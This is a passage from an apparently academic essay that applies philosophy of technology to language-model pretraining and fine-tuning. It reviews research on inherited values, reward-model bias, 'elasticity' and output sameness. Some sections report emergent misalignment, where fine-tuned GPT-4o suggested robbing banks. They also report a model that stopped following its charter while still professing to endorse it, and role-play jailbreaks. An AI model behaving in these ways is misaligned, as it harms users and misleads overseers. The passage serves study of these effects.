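Results may also not carry over to models of other sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. This reduced misalignment in a model with 120 billion parameters, but did not reliably do so in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion.

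### Rebuilding a corpus around other values

Experiments show that changing the pretraining corpus can change a base model's behaviour in ways people care about. Tice and colleagues kept the architecture, training objective and about 99% of the text the same, and cut misaligned choices by four fifths on their test. Without such an effect, Feenberg's claim that other designers could build different values into a technology would not apply to base models.

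Their results also bear on the instrumentalist idea that a society can restrict a technology for the sake of its values, but loses efficiency by doing so. Filtering is such a restriction. Adding documents is closer to what Feenberg means by redesign, and it changed behaviour far more than filtering did. It also lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for filtering, though some of this may be chance. The trade-off that instrumentalists expect did appear, but it was small relative to the change in behaviour.

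Feenberg would also ask whose values the new design serves. The aligned answer to the question about the successor is to give the successor the goals the developers specified. There are good reasons to want AIs to behave this way, but rebuilding the corpus to encourage it gives more control to the people who already design the models. The rebuilt corpus shows that redesign is possible, but other people may still have no say in it.

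The trading clerks are closer to Feenberg's example of assembly lines and work teams, because the charter divides work among crews while the alternative favors the lowest price. Midtraining could produce either kind of clerk, which fits his view that technology is ambivalent. But whoever did the fine-tuning could undo the fairer version with 164 examples. If the same is true of real systems, a group that rebuilds a corpus around its values will have little lasting influence unless it also has a say in what is done to the model afterwards.

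An instrumentalist could reply that the method is neutral because it can produce either a fair clerk or a profit-seeking one. That is a reasonable description of the method, but a shipping company that downloads a finished model gets only one of the two, and may not be able to tell which by talking to it. After the 164 examples, Baines and colleagues' model had mostly stopped following the charter, but it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

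## Does fine-tuning create a model's values or inherit them?

The trading-clerk experiment shows that fine-tuning can either pass on what a model has already learned or replace it. Anyone who says that a chatbot's values come only from fine-tuning is assuming that two different base models given identical fine-tuning would end up with the same values. Researchers can test that assumption, and some mathematics is also relevant to it.

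### Tuning as multiplication

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the outcome of preference training when it strikes the best possible balance between a high reward and staying close to the starting model:

tuned probability of y = (1/Z) · base probability of y · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β gives the reward more weight. (In the formula for preference optimisation given earlier, β multiplied the penalty, so it worked the other way round.)

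For any two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels out:

tuned odds of A to B = base odds of A to B · exp(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

In a hypothetical example, the odds of A over B are 4 to 1 in one base model and 1 to 4 in another. Both models then receive the same reward, which multiplies B's odds by 4.

| | Odds of A to B before | Odds after | A's share before | A's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
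| First base model | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Second base model | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 | 20% | 6% |

The reward moved both models toward B, but it left the sixteenfold difference between them intact.

A stronger reward makes that difference harder to see. If it multiplied B's odds by 400, the final odds of A to B would be 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,600. The models would still differ by a factor of sixteen, but both would choose B at least 99% of the time. If the reward were the same for A and B, each model would keep its original odds. So the base model should matter most on questions where the reward differs little or not at all between answers. If labellers mark down instructions for making poison but don't care where a fictional wedding takes place, fine-tuning will leave the ratio of church weddings to temple weddings roughly as it was.

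Real training departs from this ideal in several ways. It stops after a limited number of steps, and it adjusts parameters that affect many answers at once, so a reward for one kind of answer can change others. It also uses only answers that the model has produced or that someone has collected. In reinforcement learning, an answer that the base model almost never writes may never come up in training and so never be rewarded.

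Preference training usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from the base model, so with enough demonstrations and training, it could in principle make two different base models match the same demonstrations. Some later preference-training methods also drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SimPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers without comparing the model to an earlier version of itself.

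Finally, the example assumed that both models received the same reward. In practice, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which developers build from a language model.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. They had each model score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

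The 2026 study tested ten reward models from a public leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. It used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and ranked the scores each model gave to words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. The dictionary sorts words into "agency", which covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and "communion", which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

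When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that each family simply gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of about 0.4.

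The tilt is relative, though. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so their top words also leaned toward relationships, but less strongly.

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with a dictionary of moral terms. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both positive and negative prompts, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than approval.

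The team then looked for the split in the underlying language models by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. They found the same pattern in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This is the study's most direct evidence about base models, and it suggests that the difference exists before any fine-tuning. However, it comes from only one pair of small models, and answering questions is not the most natural task for a base model.

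They also turned the tuning formula around. If tuning multiplies a base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, then the ratio between any two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio gives too much weight to words that neither model would ever use. A word whose probability goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log ratio (6.9) than a word that goes from 10% to 50% (1.6). Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each word by its average probability:

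score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the word's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. The common word now scores 0.48 and the rare one practically zero. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the score picked out all ten.

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models. All the models were instruction-tuned, and Gemma was the first model in each pair. The gap generally grew with model size, so it isn't limited to small models.

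### How much preference data does it take?

These comparisons could still reflect differences in how developers trained their models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 pairs largely closed it.

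The tilt was more persistent in a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did. Its tilt did not shrink at all over the 77,000 pairs, and a gap remained after the largest run too. Two reward models from another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its tilt as well.

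All the matched runs started from instruction-tuned models, so post-training by Google, Meta and Alibaba could have contributed to what the reward models inherited. The runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might erase more of what was inherited. A preference for the word "freedom" is also very different from a position on an issue such as compulsory vaccination. But the experiments refute the idea that a reward model contains only the preferences of the people who labelled its data.

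If a developer builds the reward model on the same base as the model it will tune, the base's tilt can affect the result twice. In the invented example, suppose the reward model built on the first base multiplies B's odds by only 2, while the one built on the second base multiplies them by 8. The final odds of A to B are then 2 to 1 for the first model and 1 to 32 for the second, so preference training has widened the difference between them from a factor of 16 to a factor of 64. Using one reward model for both would avoid this, but would give both models that reward model's own tilt.

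### Tact and irrationality

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a more everyday conflict of values. In their test, someone has baked a cake that the speaker thinks deserves, for example, one star out of five. The model chooses what the speaker would say from eight descriptions, four of them negated. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to choose something like "not amazing". From many such choices, the team estimated how much weight a model gives to three aims:

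total utility = w₁ · informing the listener + w₂ · pleasing the listener + w₃ · coming across in the desired way

Researchers fine-tuned one Qwen model and one Llama model using every combination of two preference datasets and two training algorithms, for eight runs in total. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that stresses truthfulness pushed models toward informing, while one that stresses harmlessness pushed them toward pleasing. But with every combination of dataset and algorithm, Qwen still gave more weight than Llama to informing and less to how the speaker comes across.

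One exception was the estimated balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, which ended up at a similar value in all four runs with one of the two algorithms. Murthy and colleagues also call their two starting models base models, but both had already been through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a model's starting point persists, but not how much of that starting point came from pretraining.

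Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They took two models that had only been pretrained, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds. Then they measured 32 biases in every resulting model and checked which models had similar biases.

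Models with the same pretraining were more alike in their biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither factor explains the biases well. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the text may not account for the whole effect of pretraining.

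Itzhak and colleagues tested whether models judge a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. Neither pretrained model showed much bias, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the models based on OLMo still scored negative and most of those based on T5 still scored positive. The direction of the bias apparently came from the pretrained model, though it didn't show until fine-tuning. The same could be true of a political lean that Rozado's base models were too incoherent to show.

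### Do tuned models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a stronger claim, that pretrained behaviour tends to return when someone trains a tuned model further. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs. A stiff spring stretches less than a soft one under the same force, and they argue that a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to that dataset ≈ constant

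If the pretraining text were a thousand times as large as the alignment data, a little further training on other data would disturb the model's fit to the alignment data a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

The derivation treats a model as a program that compresses all its datasets together. The result is an idealisation, because real training is sequential and the pretraining text is no longer there during fine-tuning. The word "elasticity" can also mislead, because a tuned model's weights don't return by themselves as a stretched spring does, and change only if somebody trains the model again.

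Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back toward its pretrained state is easier than moving it further away. They saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training backward gave a lower error in every comparison, across three base models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The later versions were themselves trained from the earlier ones, which might make the earlier answers easier to relearn whether or not models tend to return to their pretrained state.

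To test the second prediction, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in versions of one model pretrained on more text.

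Training on unsafe answers teaches a model to give unsafe answers, so the fall in safety alone doesn't show that the model was returning to its pretrained state. Training on unrelated data is a better test. In De la Fuente and Conmy's single runs, such data erased most of the effect of fine-tuning, which fits the idea of elasticity reasonably well. The finding that more safe training left models less safe in the end is harder to explain any other way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the theory systematically over the full course of pretraining and alignment.

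### Selecting a character

A model can inherit its values from pretraining even if fine-tuning replaces the base model's default. According to the persona selection model, fine-tuning works mainly by changing which character answers. Emergent misalignment is an important piece of the evidence that Marks and colleagues give for this view.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi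 scheme or counterfeit cash.

The training data contained no examples of bank robbery. Marks and colleagues explain the broader misalignment by asking what sort of character would write the answers in the data. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than other programmers to be malicious, so training on such answers makes a malicious character more probable in general. If this explanation is right, the broader misalignment should not appear when the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts does prevent the broader misalignment, even though the code is essentially the same.

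Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

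Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, which suggests to them that the training drew on something the model already represented. After the training on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely.

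The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, so it was poorly suited to detecting anything new that fine-tuning might have created. But the experiments with adding and subtracting the feature are good evidence that a character the model had learned from ordinary text caused much of the change in its behavior.

The helpful assistant may have a similar origin. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity as they answered the same 240 questions. This activity varied most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards, to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The models' ordinary Assistant was almost at the professional end of the line, beyond nearly all the professional roles.

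One of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, has a publicly available base version. When the team fed it text the tuned version had written, they found nearly identical dimensions. This shows that the base model can distinguish these characters, but not that it would play any of them unprompted. The researchers also pushed the activity of two base models toward the Assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted toward therapists and consultants, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mostly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

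Post-training also seems to leave the other characters in place. In long conversations, the models Lu and colleagues tested stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code, but drifted away from it when a simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Keeping the models' activity within its normal range along this one dimension cut harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering their performance on the team's capability tests.

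If fine-tuning selects characters, developers choose a character without choosing all of its traits. When OpenAI researchers trained a model to give bad advice about cars, the model also suggested robbing a bank. A company that trains a model to sound like a patient consultant will presumably also get some of the opinions and manners that consultants have in the training text, including ones nobody at the company thought about.

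### Values that fine-tuning adds

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning creates a model's values. In the simplest example, Rozado used supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of politically slanted text to move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. The base models must already have learned to produce both left-wing and right-wing text, so this could also count as selecting from what they had learned. But whoever chose the fine-tuning data determined which politics the models expressed.

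Bhatia and colleagues tracked how models' stances changed during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on either WildChat or Alpaca, two popular instruction datasets. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. With WildChat, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching that level within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share barely changed, while support for immigration rose by 15 points. Both versions started from the same base model, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data or from chance.

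WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and Bhatia and colleagues think its neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended not to take sides. If so, fine-tuning created a new stance in the Llama model by copying one that OpenAI's post-training had produced in GPT-3.5.

Preference training, which followed, had less influence. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express much the same values, so training on them does little to change a model's values. When the team built a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, preference training did change the models' stances. The tuning formula would lead us to expect this, since giving two answers the same reward doesn't change their relative odds.

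Preference optimization had less influence, but it still changed the models' stances. Of the three algorithms compared on a standard dataset, SimPO raised support the most on all three topics reported, by as much as 27 points on climate change. That is more than Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration. SimPO is also the only one of the three that doesn't penalize moving away from the starting model, so the penalty may help keep earlier stances in place, though the algorithms differ in other ways too.

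These results conflict less with Christian and colleagues' than they first appear to. Fine-tuning on replies about immigration directly affects what a model says about immigration. Very few preference pairs concern whether love is greater than freedom, so on that question a reward model depends mostly on the pretrained model it started from. The coin-flip experiment is another case of fine-tuning adding something new, since the tilt appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was mostly absent from its base model.

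Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict human behavior. They used transcripts of psychology experiments with more than 208,000 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured how much probability each model assigned to what people actually did. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning, but it has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

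Tuned models tend to give less varied answers, which would by itself make them worse at predicting varied human behaviour. But the tuned models were also less accurate about which response was most likely, so reduced variety isn't the whole explanation. Their predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that post-training for correct answers then overwrites those shortcuts.

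A model can become less human-like without its values changing, and the loss doesn't show whether fine-tuning selects a character or creates one. A model that always answers as a calm, methodical consultant would predict hasty or superstitious people badly in either case. Further training doesn't always make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. It predicted human behaviour better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen, and the improvement (0.28) was about twice the average loss from reasoning training.

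## What do base models change in society whatever they are used for?

Substantive theory is about how a technology changes the lives of people who rely on it, so a base model's political lean is poor evidence for or against the theory. Better evidence would be an effect that appears among novelists, estate agents and civil servants alike, and that remains when developers change the model's biases. Heidegger and Ellul suggest different places to look for such an effect.

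### Writing as stock

Heidegger explains his idea of standing-reserve by contrasting a windmill with a coal mine. The windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. The mining company stockpiles coal so that its heat is available whenever a factory needs it. Modern technology, he writes, unlocks energy, transforms it, stores it, distributes it and switches it about.

Pretraining fits this description well. Someone who quotes a blog post uses it a little as a miller uses the wind, and readers can still see whose post it was. A developer, by contrast, collects billions of pages, converts them to tokens and trains a network whose weights then supply text for any prompt. When the Olmo 3 team dropped the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, it treated both a eulogy and a washing machine review as quantities of material of a certain grade, replaceable by any other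 page with the same score.

One could object that the eulogy is still on the web, where the family put it. Heidegger considers the same objection about the dammed Rhine, which is still a river in the landscape. He answers that it is there only as something for the tourist industry to order up. His answer is much less convincing for the eulogy, since the family can read it just as they did before.

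He applies the idea to people too. A forester walks the same path his grandfather did, but he now works for an industry that turns wood into paper, which newspapers use to make a set of opinions available on demand. Similarly, someone who explains on a forum how to fix a leaking boiler may write what they would have written in 2005, but they now also supply training text, whether they know it or not.

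Researchers could check parts of this account. Developers' documents already show how they grade text, and surveys could show whether people post less, or write differently, once they know that companies train models on their posts. But no measurement could establish that the eulogy has become standing-reserve, because that is an interpretation of what the eulogy now is. Heidegger (1962), in *The Turning*, adds that technology keeps looking like a means people control, when in fact people have to assist technology. Evidence that developers are in control would therefore not trouble him, since he expects them to appear to be.

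### The pressure to pretrain

Ellul's claim that technique has become autonomous is easier to turn into a prediction. Ellul argues that until the eighteenth century, techniques were local, slow to change and partly a matter of taste. The great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers came in at least nine shapes, which reflected the habits of different smiths rather than tests of which shape worked best. Efficiency was only one of many reasons for choosing a technique. Now, he says, technical progress follows only "its own calculus of efficiency". Nineteenth-century manufacturers put cast-iron flowers on sewing machines, but soon gave them up as wasteful. Ellul thinks people also give up talk of liberty and justice whenever it holds technique back.

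The Olmo 3 team's way of choosing a corpus by predicted test scores is a very literal calculus of efficiency. Ellul's further claim, that efficient instruments become more and more specialised, fits base models badly. His example is a machine 28 metres long that made cylinder heads for aircraft engines and became useless when the design changed. A base model is general-purpose, but it can still reduce the variety whose loss Ellul regretted, because one model can replace many different tools.

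Competition can produce something like autonomy even if nobody wants it. Suppose two companies share a market worth 200, and each can either spend 40 on pretraining a new model or keep selling its old one. If only one has a new model, it takes 160 of the 200. The table gives one company's profit.

| | Rival keeps its old model | Rival pretrains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 100 | 40 |
| Pretrain a new one | 120 | 60 |

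Each company earns more by pretraining, whatever its rival does, so both pretrain and earn 60 instead of 100. Their customers may welcome the better models, but each company would have preferred that both wait. A law firm that adopts a model only because other firms have is in much the same position.

The example also suggests how to resist the pressure. A charge of 30 on every new training run would make keeping the old model the better choice in both columns. If some government could impose this fairly simple rule on both companies, it could guide the process, which Ellul thinks nobody can do.

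Moonshot's decision to give up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability looks like a small counterexample. Ellul could call this restraint another cast-iron flower, which the company will drop once a rival pulls ahead. That prediction would be wrong if developers kept up such restraint for years under competition, but it can't be tested if every lasting restraint is counted as one that hasn't been dropped yet.

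### Tanks, rifles and the cost of training

George Orwell argues in his 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* that expensive and complicated weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He calls tanks and bombers inherently tyrannical and rifles and hand-grenades inherently democratic, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013).

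Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, compares language models to tanks, which only a few can build, and muskets, which many can. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, thought ChatGPT looked very much like a tank when it appeared in 2022, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build it. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that models would be more like muskets. More developers could build them, smaller models could do useful work on local computers, and open-source models could plausibly reach the top tier. He doesn't think a technology's tendency to concentrate or spread power fully determines its effects. Soviet dissidents spread forbidden writing with copying machines, but a manufacturer can also build in a hidden mark that identifies the machine.

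Olmo 3 gives an idea of whether pretraining requires concentrated power, in Winner's sense, or merely favours it. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about seven times as much GPU time as the 28-day reinforcement-learning run mentioned earlier:

28 days × 24 hours × 224 GPUs × 7 ≈ 1.05 million GPU-hours

This training run would take about 120 years on a single GPU, or about six weeks on a thousand. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $2.1 million, not including salaries, failed runs and data preparation.

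Pretraining at this scale therefore requires a lot of coordinated hardware, but not a giant company, let alone the closed chain of command that Winner thinks an atom bomb needs. The Allen Institute, for example, is a non-profit. However, a run a hundred times as large would cost about $210 million at the same rate, which nearly every university would be unable to afford, so cost strongly favours concentration among developers of the largest models. How much that matters depends on whether people can do what they want with smaller models, which is one of the things Stanley proposes to watch.

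Open-weight releases change who can use a base model much more than who can make one. At the University of British Columbia, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used 980 examples to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model into a simple assistant, as described in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* By comparison, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) count about 3.9 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* Even Moonshot, by one account, built K3.1 Pro without repeating K3's pretraining.

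In Stanley's worst case, a handful of companies control the models everyone uses. They can shut people out, record what people type and decide which biases to correct. Companies lose the first two powers when people run a model on their own computers. They keep some of the third, because users can fine-tune the model but can't easily supply what the developer left out of the corpus. People who download the weights also can't produce the next model themselves, and the developer can decide not to release it.

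Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as there is no answer to it. A tenant who uses a free model to write a clear complaint gains something even if the landlord has a better model, but someone who uses it to trade shares against a bank probably gains nothing.

### Is everyone's text becoming more alike?

If thousands of products start from the same few base models, their output may become more alike even if no single company controls them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They sampled 50 responses to each request from every model. They then turned each response into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared vectors a and b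 by

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the most common was that time is a river. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

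*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures need a better baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of 0.11, which makes 0.8 look very high. But two responses to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas, such as that time is a river and that time is a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, which were generated with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the effect is real but much smaller than it first appears.

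The river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human responses to find out, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. If they were right, people asked for their own words were submitting a model's instead, which is stronger evidence of social change than any of the similarity scores. It may become harder to learn how people write without a model.

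*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares models with people. Across 12 topics, people agreed on an answer 14% of the time, and different models agreed with one another substantially more often. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that all such findings depend on what one assumes independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions one includes.

Forecasting is a good example of Jo's point. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose that half the outcomes are 1, and that two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of s. Their errors will still correlate at

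0.25 / (0.25 + s²),

which is 0.8 when s is 0.25. Forecasters with some skill would get a lower correlation in this way, so the three models may well share many mistakes. But the correlation alone doesn't establish it.

The most relevant evidence for substantive theory comes from writing done with a model's help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar, and another in which writing with InstructGPT reduced the variety of essays. This resembles Feenberg's example of fast food, since each writer gets a better story and nobody chooses the loss of variety. Still, the experiments covered particular writing tasks, and a culture could have other sources of variety.

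### What comes from pretraining?

Most of this research tested assistants, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the sameness comes from pretraining, alignment or something else. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the base model through each later stage. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers. Diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the "Think" version, which reasons step by step, and 0.11 in the "Instruct" version, which answers directly. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

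The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Post-training doesn't have to narrow a model this much, as the last row shows. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think version's early loss of variety to its demonstrations, which came from just two other models. Some of the variety lost was in wrong answers, which matters little. Narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the drop on a programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the tuned models' stories were much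 more alike.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The stories became more varied with model size in the base versions and less varied in the tuned ones. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows a model through the stages of its training, also attributes a loss of variety in theme, emotion and style to post-training.

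Hamilton and Mimno had four current models write 20,000 stories, and 88% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words. Half had a lighthouse in them, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name that appeared some 900 times as often as in contemporary novels. These words are rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data, even in the fiction. They are more common in the stories used for post-training, but fewer than 4% of those stories contain any of them. Counting words in either dataset would not have predicted how often the models use the name Elias.

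Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness is already latent in base models. When they prompted the Llama 3.1 8B base model with "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, it compared time to a river 87% of the time. With the same opening, the Olmo 3 base model compared time to a thief in 85% of responses, and the Qwen3 base model did so in 76%.

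Fortier and colleagues also added a single metaphor for each topic to Llama's fine-tuning data. When the metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison then appeared in 48% to 92% of responses. A metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in a further test the model learned an implausible metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. The cheerful opening may also elicit assistant text that was already in these base models' training data. In that case, some of the latent sameness came from the fine-tuning of older models.

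Both sides could be partly right. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that annotators tend to favour responses that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose that the reward therefore includes α times the logarithm of the base model's probability. In the formula for preference training, where β is the weight on the reward, the result is

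tuned odds = (base odds)^(1 + αβ).

If αβ is 1, base odds of 10 to 1 for "river" over "thief" become 100 to 1. Pretraining would then determine the favourite metaphor, and post-training would make it hard to get any other. This fits the measurements reasonably well, since base models have favourites but post-training accounts for most of the lost variety. Elias is an exception, because the pretraining text doesn't explain why it is a favourite.

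### Destiny or design?

An instrumentalist can say that markets, laws and users produce all of these effects. Investors decide who can afford to pretrain, laws determine whose writing companies may use, and users can reject a model's first draft. The evidence partly supports this. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, agreement fell for all but one pair of models in a version of the task that called for different answers.

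A weakness in the argument that users can reword their prompts is that only someone who reads many people's results would notice the problem. A best man who asks for a wedding speech may get a good one, but he can't see that a thousand other best men got nearly the same speech, so he has no reason to reword his prompt.

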